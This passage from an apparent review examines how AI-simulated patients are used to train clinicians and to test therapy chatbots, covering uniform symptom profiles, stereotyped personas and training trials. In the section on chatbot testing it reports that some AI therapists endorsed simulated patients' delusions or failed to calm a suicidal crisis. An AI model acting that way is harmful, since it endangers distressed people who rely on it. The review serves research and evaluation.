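The moderate band runs from 10 to 14, so a total of 18 counts as moderately severe. By the same reasoning, a mild patient would score 9, the top of the mild band, and a severe one 27, the maximum. A real person usually reaches a moderate score with some symptoms nearly every day and others not at all.

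The models' median totals were 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe. Only the median for severe depression falls in the band that the profile named. "Mild depression" is a diagnosis, and clinicians usually start to suspect depression at a total of 10, which could justify totals above the mild band. To check this, the researchers left out the severity for two models and described only a mild effect on daily life. The totals still exceeded the mild band in 94 and 98 percent of responses.

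The hypothesis also predicts that AI patients will have too many symptoms. In responses with total scores from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" to 0–4.5 percent of questions, while real people gave that answer to 10–15 percent. More than 99 percent of the simulated responses included all of the first eight symptoms, compared with about half of the real ones.

The researchers found the same lack of variety on other questionnaires, covering anxiety, general distress, physical complaints, obsessions, trauma and eating disorders. Real people varied 1.5 to 11 times more than the models, depending on the model and the questionnaire. The models were still selective about symptoms. On the list of physical complaints, they reported fainting spells far less often than real people with the same totals (21 percent against 76 percent), because fainting isn't typical of the condition the models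 had to portray.

Most of these comparisons used survey respondents, who might differ from patients in treatment. A sample of 2,359 older adults in rural China partly avoids this problem, because they had depression and were about to enter a treatment trial. Their answers varied 3.2 to 8.2 times more than the models' did, and they were less likely than Americans with the same total scores to have all nine symptoms.

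Better prompts helped only somewhat. The table gives the median result for seven models, where 100 percent would mean that AI patients varied as much on the PHQ-9 as real people with the same total scores.

| What the model received | Variety compared with real people |
|---|---|
| A severity | 16% |
| A severity and a short biography | 23% |
| A severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
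| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| A CACTUS intake form | 39% |
| A *TalkDep* persona | 41% |
| Five real people's answers as examples | 48% |

Larger models weren't reliably more varied, and letting models reason before answering didn't solve the problem either. None of the 52 configurations in that comparison exceeded 57 percent of real diversity. The 17 models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

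### People who pretend to be ill

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient, whether human or AI, produces a textbook case. Psychiatrists in Wündrich's study found actors' cases more typical than real ones. To test this idea, the researchers used public data from a study by Irena Boskovic and Luciano Giromini in which some students had faked an injury.

All the students completed a 20-item questionnaire about trauma symptoms. Sixty-nine had suffered a psychological or physical injury. Another 39 had not, but the experimenters told them that an injury would reduce their tuition fees and that nobody would find out if they lied. These 39 students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.03). The 17 models, playing a genuinely injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often. Unprepared students with a motive to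 lie therefore answered more like injured students than any of the models did.

The sample is small and comes from a single study, which covered students with one kind of complaint and included no trained actors. In a further analysis that accounted for how common each symptom was, the fakers used "not at all" somewhat less than the injured students did, though every model differed from the injured students by more. Still, the study suggests that pretending alone doesn't explain the models' uniformity. The fakers had chosen their own imaginary injuries, so each may have pictured a particular person with some symptoms and not others.

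### From questionnaires to interviews

Trainees talk to AI patients rather than read their questionnaires, so uniform questionnaire answers might not matter if the conversations differ. The researchers therefore interviewed seven of the models using a fixed script with a question about each PHQ-9 symptom, such as "How has your energy been during the day?" Another model then read each transcript and rated the symptoms.

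When the profile gave only a severity, raters found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5 percent of interviews, whereas 49 to 85 percent of real people with the same totals have all eight. Five graduate students without clinical training also found all eight in each of the 14 such interviews in their sample of transcripts. Interviews with the *TalkDep* personas varied more, but still 1.6 to 2.2 times less than interviews in which models played real people's symptoms.

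The script made every patient discuss every symptom, which rarely happens in real conversations. The researchers also used the published personas without the software that normally runs them. A system such as PatientAct, which withholds parts of the profile until trust is high enough, might therefore produce more varied patients.

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) tested two complete simulators, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, in freer conversations with an AI counsellor. They ran each with seven models and compared the patients with people in acted or crowdsourced conversations about depression. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40 percent of the human speakers were still stuck in their problem. The AI patients began to reflect and change at about the third turn, and their mood went from negative to positive in much the same way. At any turn, 30 to 50 percent of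 the human speakers said something emotionally neutral, which the AI patients rarely did. The range of vocabulary also varied much less among the AI patients than among the people.

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the human speakers in this comparison weren't patients in therapy. But acted conversations are a reasonable standard for judging training, since AI patients are replacing actors. The study also suggests that the simulator's design matters more than the model's size. Patient-Ψ usually came closer to the human conversations than Roleplay-doh did with the same model, and some small models did better than larger ones.

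Adding rules about how patients should talk can make them more alike. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health chatbots, warns that too many restrictions on style make all of a model's patients share a few habits, such as never disclosing anything or always writing a single sentence. Someone who met only one of these patients might find it suitably guarded.

### What an examiner can't detect

Uniform patients also make it hard to test whether someone can assess depression. *The Average Patient* treated its interviewer and rater as an assessment agent, a program that questions patients and reports their symptoms, and compared it with an imaginary agent that reported every symptom as present.

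When patients' profiles specified only a severity, the agent that judged whether each symptom was present could not be distinguished from one that always said yes, because almost no symptoms were ever absent. The researchers then gave the models real people's PHQ-9 answers as private background. These patients lacked about 19 percent of the first eight symptoms. The agent that judged each symptom was right 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the one that always said yes. A trainee who ticked every box would also score undeservedly well with the severity-only patients.

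The type of profile also changed how accurate the agent seemed at judging severity. It placed 42 to 61 percent of patients in the correct band when their profiles contained real symptoms, but only 20 to 26 percent when their profiles gave just a severity level. Much of the error in the second group came from the patients, because those meant to be moderately ill described something worse. An examiner who marked trainees against the assigned severity would therefore penalise those who correctly judged what the patient described.

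Trainees who practise with AI patients may not see how much real patients vary in whether they have suicidal thoughts. At least 95 percent of the AI patients whose profiles specified moderate or worse depression disclosed thoughts of being better off dead. Only about 42 percent of real people with questionnaire totals from 15 to 24 report such thoughts. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on the simulated questionnaires to predict these thoughts from the other eight answers. The model predicted a probability near zero for anyone who scored below 10 on those eight questions, and 73 to 99 percent for scores of 15 or more, where the true figure was between 38.5 and 57.5 percent.

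Trainees who practise on such patients could learn the same rule, that very depressed people are suicidal and mildly depressed people aren't. The assumption about mildly depressed people is dangerous. Trainees would also rarely meet a very depressed patient who truthfully denies being suicidal.

### Borrowing symptoms from real people

Giving a model a real person's symptoms is the most promising way so far to make AI patients vary as real ones do. The prompt listed how often the person had experienced each of the nine symptoms, with an instruction never to recite them as a list. The resulting interviews had half to two-thirds of the variety in the real answers. Raters' scores also correlated fairly closely with the given symptoms (0.70 to 0.83).

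The models still exaggerated mild symptoms. When the profile listed a symptom as occurring on "several days", the graduate students rated it as more frequent in 75 percent of cases and the rating model did so in 91 percent. Since the students also overrated these symptoms, part of the problem must lie in how the AI patients described them.

Using real answers may also raise privacy concerns. As an alternative, the researchers generated artificial profiles from a statistical model of the survey data. Interviews based on these profiles varied about as much as those based on real answers. However, the model treats symptoms as independent once overall severity is known, so it loses some of the links between them, such as between poor sleep and tiredness.

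A designer who starts from nine symptom ratings still has to supply a history and a way of talking. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) drew on broader information. Its researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the past two years about their diagnoses, symptoms, treatment and what they wanted from a therapist, and turned 150 of them into personas. The researchers used these personas to evaluate AI therapists, but trainers could build a set of practice patients the same way.

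### Stereotyped stories and uniform symptoms

Varying a set of patients by adding an ethnicity, gender or nationality to each profile can fill their stories with stereotypes and leave their symptoms much the same.

*Almost Clinical* (2026) reports how often marijuana appeared in artificial mental health records. In Llama's stories, it appeared 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times across two sets about Afro-Caribbean patients. In Mistral's, it appeared 26 and 77 times. Even allowing for the extra set, the difference between groups was far larger for Llama, so the choice of model matters a great deal. GPT-4 also wrote stereotyped patient cases that didn't reflect how conditions are distributed among groups, according to earlier research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

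AI patients' symptoms may vary too little between cultures. Clinical studies have found that many East Asian patients emphasise physical symptoms of depression, such as tiredness and pain, while Western patients more often emphasise sadness or loss of interest. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked five models to choose symptoms for depressed people from six countries. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and instructions reproduced the expected difference. The models mostly ranked symptoms the same way whatever the nationality. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi helped some models but made no significant difference overall. Four of the five models were small, and nationality is a crude substitute for culture, but a trainee could easily get a "Japanese patient" with the same symptoms as an American one.

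Keough (2026) carried out the largest audit of this kind in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*. He combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 profiles. Four inexpensive models each answered a set of questionnaires 30 times per profile in each of two formats, for a total of 28,800 responses. In the prompt, he specified no severity and asked for answers that were statistically likely for that group. The main measure was the PHQ-8.

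The individual responses made sense, but the simulated population did not match any real one. Of the responses that scored at least 10, the usual threshold for depression, 97.3 percent met the diagnostic rule requiring low mood or loss of interest on more than half the days. But in every group that Keough could compare with survey data, the simulated people scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. About 18 percent reached the threshold for depression, compared with 7.5 percent of real adults. Yet none of the 14,400 responses for cisgender (non-transgender) people scored in the severe range, although about one in 170 real adults does.

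A set of AI patients for training doesn't have to match the population, since a trainee learns little from a series of healthy people. Some of the excess may also arise because the comparison survey was older and interviewers asked its questions aloud. The lack of severe cases matters more. The models in *The Average Patient* produced very high scores when the profile specified severe depression, so designers who want such patients apparently have to request them.

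The simulation's errors in the differences between groups are harder to excuse. In the survey data, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. In the simulation they scored 0.13 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. No trainee would notice a gap this small, but a researcher who used simulated patients to study racial disparities might conclude that there weren't any.

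However, the models scored transgender women 2.7 points higher than cisgender women, and transgender men 3.4 points higher than cisgender men. All 16 severe responses in the study came from transgender profiles. Keough found no national data that could show whether a difference of this size is accurate. The difference also ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points depending on the model. Trainees who practised with such profiles might come to expect severe illness in transgender patients because of which model their school had bought.

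His results show that repeating a prompt is a poor way to create new patients. Two responses to the same prompt differed by less than two points on average, although they fell into different severity categories about a third of the time. This variation is enough to disrupt an examination that needs a standardized patient, but far too little to give a trainee a different patient to practice with. The results don't measure how much individuals within a group differ, because each group had only one profile.

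### Chatbots tested on the same few patients

Developers also use AI patients to test chatbots that offer therapy or emotional support. *TherapyGym* (2026), which uses patients from Patient-Ψ, explains that testing on real patients at scale would repeatedly expose them to chatbots that may harm them. But a chatbot can pass a test with AI patients because the test leaves out the kinds of patients it would have handled badly.

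The sets of AI patients are often small. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a safety test with 10 personas, none of them young people, and acknowledges that they can't reflect the full range of people who seek help from chatbots. *TherapyProbe* (2026) has 12 personas, which vary across four conditions, three attachment styles and three attitudes to therapy. That makes 36 possible combinations, so at least two-thirds of them go untested.

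Running more conversations with the same personas doesn't make the patients more varied. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as therapists for simulated patients with alcohol problems. The 369 sessions used only 15 personas, about 25 sessions for each. The patients' hopelessness and confidence changed in response to what the therapist said. Some of the AI therapists endorsed patients' delusions or failed to calm a suicidal crisis.

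These failures are useful evidence even if the patients were too alike, because the chatbot therapists did respond that way to something a person might plausibly say. Finding no failures would have been much less informative, because it would have shown only that the chatbots could handle those 15 people as a language model played them.

Developers can also mistake uniform severity for a sign of quality. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), the researchers had each persona complete a questionnaire for its condition. All of them scored in the severe or clinical range, which the researchers took as confirming that the personas behaved consistently with their diagnoses. This is weak evidence of realism, because models tend to exaggerate a labelled condition. The test also included no personas with mild symptoms, so it could not show whether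 a companion app might treat such users as more ill than they are or fail to notice their symptoms.

Direct evidence from outside mental health shows that simulated people can make a test too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on tasks completed with AI assistants. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike, and they showed little realistic frustration, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, in customer service tasks, testing with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

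Basing the personas on real conversations reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *SIM-UT* (2026) did this for chatbots that advise people in Kenya, South Africa and India on how urgently they need medical care, and local teams checked the personas. Real users' conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones, so the paper recommends that people keep monitoring the chatbots after release.

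## What trainees learn from AI patients

A beginner could learn a good deal from an AI patient that an expert finds unconvincing, or very little from one that seems real, so only trials with trainees can show how much they learn. In the simplest trials, trainees rate their own confidence afterwards. More demanding trials test them with another AI patient or a human actor, and the most demanding assess how they treat real patients.

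### Confidence

In the Foggia pilot (Merla, 2026), students who practised with an AI patient reported far more confidence than those who did ordinary role-play (d = 1.18). The groups did not differ significantly in communication apprehension, the anxiety people feel about talking to others. The practice was part of a 20-hour course, and the students filled in the questionnaires only once, at seven days, so nobody knows how confident they were beforehand. Nobody had validated the Italian translation of the confidence questionnaire.

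A much larger trial favoured actors. In *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025), third-year medical students at Nottingham and Lincoln trained with both an AI patient and an actor, in random order and about a day apart. Of the 396 students, 378 answered at least one survey. In the AI session, students worked alone, speaking aloud with each of three AI patients at least twice, and software graded every attempt. The actor session lasted three hours and was shared by a group of five or six. Each student interviewed the actor once, watched the others, and got feedback from the tutor, the group and the actor.

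The students rated their own communication skills out of 10 before and after each session. Their average rose by 1.14 points with the AI patients and 1.50 with the actors, a difference of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.60). They were also more satisfied with the actors (9.21 against 8.09), and the widest gap was in how engaged they felt. Excluding setup costs, the AI session cost about half as much (£33.48 per student against £61.75).

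The difference in gains may mean little, because the average rating afterwards was almost the same, 7.84 with the AI patients and 7.86 with the actors. Students had rated themselves lower before the actor session. Most of the added confidence also seems to have gone by the next day. Just before their second session, 26 hours after the first, students who had started with the AI rated themselves 6.26 on average, and those who had started with the actor 6.62. Both figures are more than a point below the ratings students gave straight after a session. Tyrrell and colleagues checked them to make sure that the first session hadn't distorted the results of the second.

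The trial also covered only basic history-taking and left out upset or angry patients. About 69 percent of the students completed all six assigned AI conversations.

Much of the research relies on this kind of self-rating alone. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 11 studies, only a minority of which used an examination or raters who didn't know how the trainees had practised.

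### Practice with and without feedback

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* reports on the CARE trial, which measured what trainees wrote as well as how confident they felt. All 94 trainees were in the United States or Britain and had less than a year's counselling experience. Most had studied or were studying psychology, social work, nursing or counselling.

Each novice took part in one 75-minute session on Zoom. After a five-minute tutorial, they spent ten minutes typing to an AI patient, a 35-year-old man who felt abandoned after the holidays. They then practised for 20 minutes with a second patient, a veteran who wanted to see his children again. The researchers randomly assigned each novice to do this practice with or without AI feedback, which commented on their replies and offered alternatives. Finally, everyone spent ten minutes with a third patient,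 a young adult who had low mood and whose parents favoured a sibling.

Software then labelled every message the novices had written in the first and last conversations. The scores for empathy, reflections and questions were the share of messages that used each skill well. The score for suggestions was the share of messages that used them badly, so a lower score is better.

| Share of messages with | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback | Difference between groups (d) |
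|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points | 0.72 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 points | +3.7 points | 0.20 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 points | +6.6 points | 0.22 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 points | −5.5 points | 0.02 |

Empathy fell among the novices who practised alone (d = −0.52). It rose a little among those who had feedback, though this could be due to chance. The gap between the groups was fairly large (d = 0.72) and was the only significant difference between them.

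The paper also reports that the feedback group improved significantly in reflections and questions. But the other group improved slightly in both, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that feedback affected empathy, but weak evidence that it improved reflections or questions. The ClientBot trial found a clear effect on reflections, so the two trials' results differ somewhat on what feedback improves.

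Within the feedback group, novices who saw more examples of empathic replies during practice later wrote more of their own. This suggests that the feedback worked at least partly through these examples, although the researchers didn't control how many each novice saw.

The scores may overstate how much the feedback helped, because the researchers trained the feedback model and the scoring software on the same expert-annotated conversations. A novice who picked up the style of the feedback would tend to write messages that the software rated as empathic, whether or not a distressed person would find them comforting. The software matched expert labels for strong empathy 81 percent of the time, roughly as often as the experts agreed with one another, but the researchers had used the same labels to tune it.

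### What the AI patients rewarded

The researchers think these results arose because the novices learned from how the patients reacted. The patients had instructions to doubt any advice, so novices who offered a solution met resistance, and both groups made fewer poor suggestions by the end. Feedback can't have been the reason, since the two groups improved by almost the same amount. But the patients responded the same way to empathic and cold messages, and novices who didn't learn from feedback that empathy mattered gradually stopped trying to show it.

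The prompt for the man who was lonely after the holidays fits this account. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt, which contains eight rules. One is to question whether a suggestion is feasible or right for him, and none mentions empathy. The same researchers later wrote a patient called Katrina, a depressed woman whose rules include opening up gradually if the therapist is empathic and patient.

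The novices' written reflections on their own sessions are also consistent with this. After the last conversation, 48 percent of those who had practised alone listed giving suggestions as something they had done well, compared with 14 percent of those who had received feedback. Some had kept rewording the same solution, hoping to persuade the patient. They had learned from the patients' resistance that their advice wasn't working, but not what to do instead.

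This is still an interpretation, because the trial did not vary how the patients responded. Testing it would require some novices to practise with a patient who opens up in response to empathy and others with one who doesn't.

The order of the patients is also a problem, because everyone met the same three in the same order, and the last was less open about her feelings than the first. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* gives this as a second reason for the fall in empathy. A novice has to ask more questions when a patient says little about how she feels, and has fewer feelings to respond to. The last patient may also have invited less advice than the lonely man, which would explain the fall in poor suggestions even if nobody had learned anything. But the order can't explain why the two groups differed in empathy, because both met the same final patient.

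The trial also had no group that skipped the practice. Novices who had spent those 20 minutes reading might have become less empathic with the last patient too. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for adding feedback than for the idea that practice without feedback does harm.

The patients were apparently indifferent to empathy, but the novices didn't notice anything missing and rated all three between 6.1 and 6.3 out of 7 for authenticity. One participant with experience of addiction work thought the patients refused help too consistently. This participant said that after the third or fourth suggestion, most real people would say "Oh, that's a really good idea" just to end the discussion.

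A patient's reactions can also conflict with the written feedback, and a beginner has no easy way to tell which to believe. One novice kept suggesting a religious leader, against the feedback, because the patient had responded openly to the idea. The novice may have been right, since the feedback was sometimes wrong. One novice received criticism for assuming feelings that the patient had stated outright. The participant with addiction experience found it "a little scary" that the feedback kept recommending empathy with the veteran when the safety of his children was in doubt.

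### When confidence and skill diverge

Novices who practised alone became more confident in listening, restating, asking open questions and reflecting feelings. Their average confidence rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7 (d = 0.44), while the software recorded less empathy in their messages. The researchers also ranked the novices by confidence and by measured skill. At the start, the group that practised alone ranked 11.6 percentile points lower for confidence than for skill, but by the end it ranked 5.7 points higher. Confidence hardly changed in the feedback group, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant, so feedback can't be relied on to keep confidence in check.

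The quarter of novices with the lowest scores overestimated themselves most. Part of this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, comes from sorting people by their scores. Someone of ordinary ability and confidence who scores badly on one short test through bad luck will look overconfident. The shift in the group that practised alone is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this sorting. If trainees' confidence had been the measure of success, practising alone would have appeared to work.

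The Stanford group faced a similar conflict when it took CARE into a graduate psychotherapy course, this time with AI patients that spoke aloud. Louie and colleagues wanted to know which activity after a practice session was most useful, but had only 25 students and five weeks. They used a micro-randomized trial, in which software randomly assigns an activity after every session, so that each student tries several. The typical student was randomized seven times.

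The activities differed in whether students received AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular replies. Students who got feedback on particular replies had to compare each one with an AI alternative, consider how the patient would have reacted to the alternative, and write a new version. When they revised a reply, they usually combined their original with the AI's version instead of copying the AI.

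Students rated this activity highest, giving the session's value an average of 5.90 out of 7. That was 1.29 points more than after general reflection without feedback (confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). But they asked fewer strong questions in their next session (−0.129, confidence interval −0.25 to −0.01). If the score is the share of replies, as in the earlier trial, that is about 13 fewer per 100 replies.

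Louie and colleagues suggest that the students were trying out other techniques. This is plausible, since the course had moved on to repairing a strained relationship with a client, while the software still scored basic skills. The result could also be due to chance, because the analysis was exploratory, it compared three activities on four skills, and the interval only just excludes zero.

The finding about usefulness has weaknesses too. A software fault affected 48 percent of the times students should have reflected on the whole session, and some students never saw the reflection questions. Students completed only one of 48 such reflections, so their favourite activity was being compared with one they almost never completed. The result held when the researchers handled the affected sessions differently, though the advantage shrank to 1.00. Neither finding is firm, but a teacher who chose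 activities by students' ratings alone would not have known that the questions students asked might get worse.

People with some training can also miss problems that a professional would see. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) describes a study in Singapore in which 12 trained peer supporters chatted with a simulated client in distress. Peer supporters offer emotional support without a professional licence, often drawing on their own experience. During the chats, they saw suggested replies and graphs of the client's emotions. Six professionals, including a clinical psychologist, counsellors and a medical social worker, then reviewed recordings of the sessions.

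The peer supporters and the professionals both thought the system could improve training. The peer supporters engaged seriously with the client, but the professionals consistently found faults in their replies, such as missed signs of distress and advice given too early. The peer supporters made these mistakes despite the help on the screen.

Some of the disagreement is about what good support is. Peer supporters learn to keep someone company in their distress and to share their own experience, while clinicians learn to assess risk and steer the conversation. A professional may therefore mark down a reply that another peer supporter would admire. Missing a sign of distress is harder to excuse on those grounds. The study is small and didn't test whether anyone learned anything, but it is a good reason to have someone with clinical experience review volunteers' practice sessions.

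### Performance with a human actor

A test with a human actor is more convincing because a trainee can't pass it just by learning how one piece of software behaves. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 51 health care students and clinicians, mostly from Rochester, New York. Their AI patient, SOPHIE, is an animated 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer who talks to the trainee on a video call.

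Twenty-six participants had three conversations with SOPHIE in 30 minutes, one each on responding to emotion, stating the prognosis clearly, and finding out what the patient wanted from her care. They received feedback after each conversation. The other 25 participants spent the same time reading about the same skills. Before and after training, everyone had a video call with an actor who played a patient with advanced cancer. The actor and four raters scored each call. The raters watched recordings and didn't know how the participant had trained or which call came first. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the maximum.

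| Skill | Reading, before | Reading, after | SOPHIE, before | SOPHIE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to emotion | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Being explicit | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Involving the patient | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Haut and colleagues compared how much each group gained:

extra gain = (0.67 − 0.52) − (0.65 − 0.59) = 0.09

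The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.14, so SOPHIE's advantage is statistically clear. However, the two groups finished almost level, and exactly level in responding to emotion. Most of the extra gain comes from the SOPHIE group's lower starting point, which was a matter of chance. Some of those participants may just have had a bad first call, and they would have done better the second time without any training. If b is the proportion of the starting gap that would have remained anyway, the estimated benefit is

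benefit = (0.67 − 0.65) + b × (0.59 − 0.52) = 0.02 + 0.07b

This gives 0.02 if the whole gap would have closed by itself and 0.09 if none of it would. The published figure is therefore at the top of the plausible range.

The trial shows that practice with an AI patient can carry over to a conversation with a person, at least on the same day. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI patient rather than the feedback, because the group that only read had neither. Participants rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5 and the character's realism 3.4. Some found her robotic when she said things like "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions." A line like that rewards the trainee for doing the right thing, but it is so explicit that it offers little practice in reading a real patient's reaction.

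Reading is also a weak comparison for an AI patient. *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one with people playing patients. At China Medical University, 40 senior medical students practised for two hours with an AI patient they could talk to, and 42 practised with four students who had acting experience. Both groups then had a consultation with a human simulated patient, which assessors scored on SEGUE, a checklist of 25 things a doctor should do.

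Both groups started at about 13 points. The AI group reached 18.53 and the group that practised with people reached 17.33, a medium difference (d = 0.51). But the AI group also received suggestions for improvement after each practice conversation, which followed the checklist that the assessors used, while the other group got no feedback during training. Specific feedback has a sizeable effect of its own in communication courses with human patients, so it could account for the whole difference.

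The AI group did significantly better only on checklist items that count if the student does them once, such as addressing the patient politely. Seventeen items are of this kind, and they are the easiest to learn from a list of things one forgot. The other eight require the student to keep something up throughout, such as avoiding leading questions.

The AI group also practised slightly more, averaging 4.10 conversations against 3.79. The paper reports conflicting results on whether this matters. The AI group's advantage remains statistically significant in one analysis that adjusts for starting score and amount of practice (p = 0.01), but not in another that appears to make the same adjustment (p = 0.163). Sun and colleagues conclude that the AI patient's advantage probably comes from more practice and structured feedback, and that it doesn't necessarily improve empathy or the ability to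 relate to patients.

In the St Andrews trial, Wang and colleagues assigned 50 medical students by coin toss, 22 to use SimPatient and 28 to go without it. Everyone took the normal communication course, and the SimPatient group was also asked to complete at least ten typed consultations of 20 minutes or more. The researchers then compared each student's scores, relative to the pass mark, at the communication station of the university's own OSCE in May 2024 and May 2025.

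Both groups improved, and the SimPatient group improved by an estimated 4.4 points more. The confidence interval runs from −13.6 to 22.4, so this is no evidence of a benefit. Students' scores typically varied by about 22 points, so the interval also includes large effects in either direction, and the trial doesn't show that SimPatient is useless. The trial covers a year, but students had the AI patient only for the last three months. The two examinations also used different stations, and the second was harder. Thirteen students didn't complete what the study required, and the paper is inconsistent about whether their final exam scores were available.

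Wang and colleagues think SimPatient may have been too easy. It answered sensibly but gave few emotional cues, and its story didn't take unexpected turns, so students had little chance to practise responding to emotion or surprises.

Other trials they summarise had better results. In one with 56 students, those who practised taking a history with a GPT-based patient scored 86.79 in a clinical examination, compared with 73.64 for those who did conventional role-play. In a study of 145 students without random assignment, the difference was much smaller, 28.1 against 27.1. Taking a history mostly involves asking for the right facts, so doing it well is weak evidence of how trainees will respond to somebody who is frightened or ashamed.

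### A trial that varies the patient's reactions

A trial at the Second Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, China, made the comparison that the CARE trial lacked. Syfrah, a website that reproduces clinical trial records, lists it as NCT07615621. The researchers randomly assigned 195 resident doctors to practise breaking bad news with one of three patients. The first was an AI patient whose mood, openness and defensiveness changed in response to how the doctor spoke. The second used the same voice system and cases, but its manner didn't adapt. The third was a human actor.

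Each doctor had two 45-minute sessions and took an examination with a human actor about four weeks later. Two experts who didn't know how the doctors had trained scored the examination from 9 to 45, based on how clearly the doctor gave the news, how they responded to emotion and how they handled the conversation. If doctors who practised with the adaptive patient did better than those who practised with the fixed one, that would strongly support the idea that trainees learn from a patient's reactions. The four-week delay makes this a harder test than the same-day trials.

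The trial also measured response contingency, but only by asking the doctors whether the patient seemed to react to them. Their answers would be useful for checking whether they noticed the difference, but wouldn't show that the patient reacted to the right things, because a patient who became upset at random might also seem responsive.

The trial's registry record, last updated in May 2026, contains no results. The researchers didn't submit it until that month, after the last doctor had completed the trial in March, so registration didn't commit them to a main outcome before they could see the data.

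### Behaviour with real patients

None of the trials described here measured how trainees behaved with real patients or whether those patients were better off. Haut and colleagues write that SOPHIE's effect on clinical practice has yet to be assessed. This matters because clinicians in Curtis's trial communicated better with actors after training, but their real patients noticed no improvement.

The test would be easier to run on a text-based crisis line than on a hospital ward, because crisis-line volunteers type to real people much as they type to an AI patient, and the conversations leave a written record. A service could randomly choose which new volunteers practise with AI patients, then have experienced counsellors score everyone's first real conversations without knowing who had practised. The service would have to protect the privacy of the people who contacted it and would need enough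 volunteers to detect a modest effect.

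## Keeping an AI patient in character

Most of the practice conversations in these trials were short. A counselling session usually lasts closer to an hour, which gives an AI patient more chances to behave unlike the person in its profile. Character drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned character during a conversation. It matters for training because a trainee can't tell whether the patient has changed in response to the trainee or because the model has drifted.

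### How the role breaks down

Suppose a profile describes Martin, an invented 52-year-old bus driver who has been mildly depressed since his divorce. He lives alone, has no thoughts of suicide, and hasn't told his daughter how he feels.

The simplest failure is for the AI to contradict the patient's profile. Martin's profile says he hasn't told his daughter, but when a trainee who has misremembered an earlier answer asks how she reacted, he says, "She was lovely about it. She rings every night now." Real people also contradict themselves, often because they are ashamed or hiding something, and a good counsellor notices. A trainee who learns that contradictions are usually software errors may stop noticing them.

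Martin can also slip out of character and act as a helpful assistant again. When the trainee admits to not knowing what to ask next, he starts coaching: "That's fine. You could explore how my sleep affects my mood, and remember to leave some silences." According to *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), AI patients often revert to the assistant, especially when students fail to give clear clinical cues; if so, the weakest students probably see this most.

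Martin may also recover without cause. The trainee says that the divorce sounds hard, and Martin answers, "Thank you, I feel so much lighter. I'll ring my daughter tonight and join a gym." *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients who go from clinical depression to thriving after only a few turns. The early improvement that Hoang and colleagues measured in Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh is a milder form of the same fault.

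An AI patient can also escalate, showing more severe symptoms than the written case describes. The trainee asks about his evenings, and Martin says, "I sit there with the tablets in front of me." The trainee should then stop and assess his safety, but the written case that the examiner marks against includes no suicide risk. *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment* reports that GPT-4 tended to make simulated patients' symptoms too severe, especially in mild depression. Stressing one aspect of a case in the prompt could also make the model exaggerate that aspect.

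Some of these failures are present from the first reply, so they aren't drift. If the model plays the patient as too ill from the start, it has misread the profile, and repeating the profile is unlikely to help.

### Provoking the client on purpose

*Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* tests whether VirCo, a simulated client for German students of online counselling, stays in character when the counsellor behaves oddly. Experts wrote seven personas, drawing on email counselling and forum posts. One, Lina, gave up cannabis a week ago after smoking about seven joints a day, but her husband still smokes.

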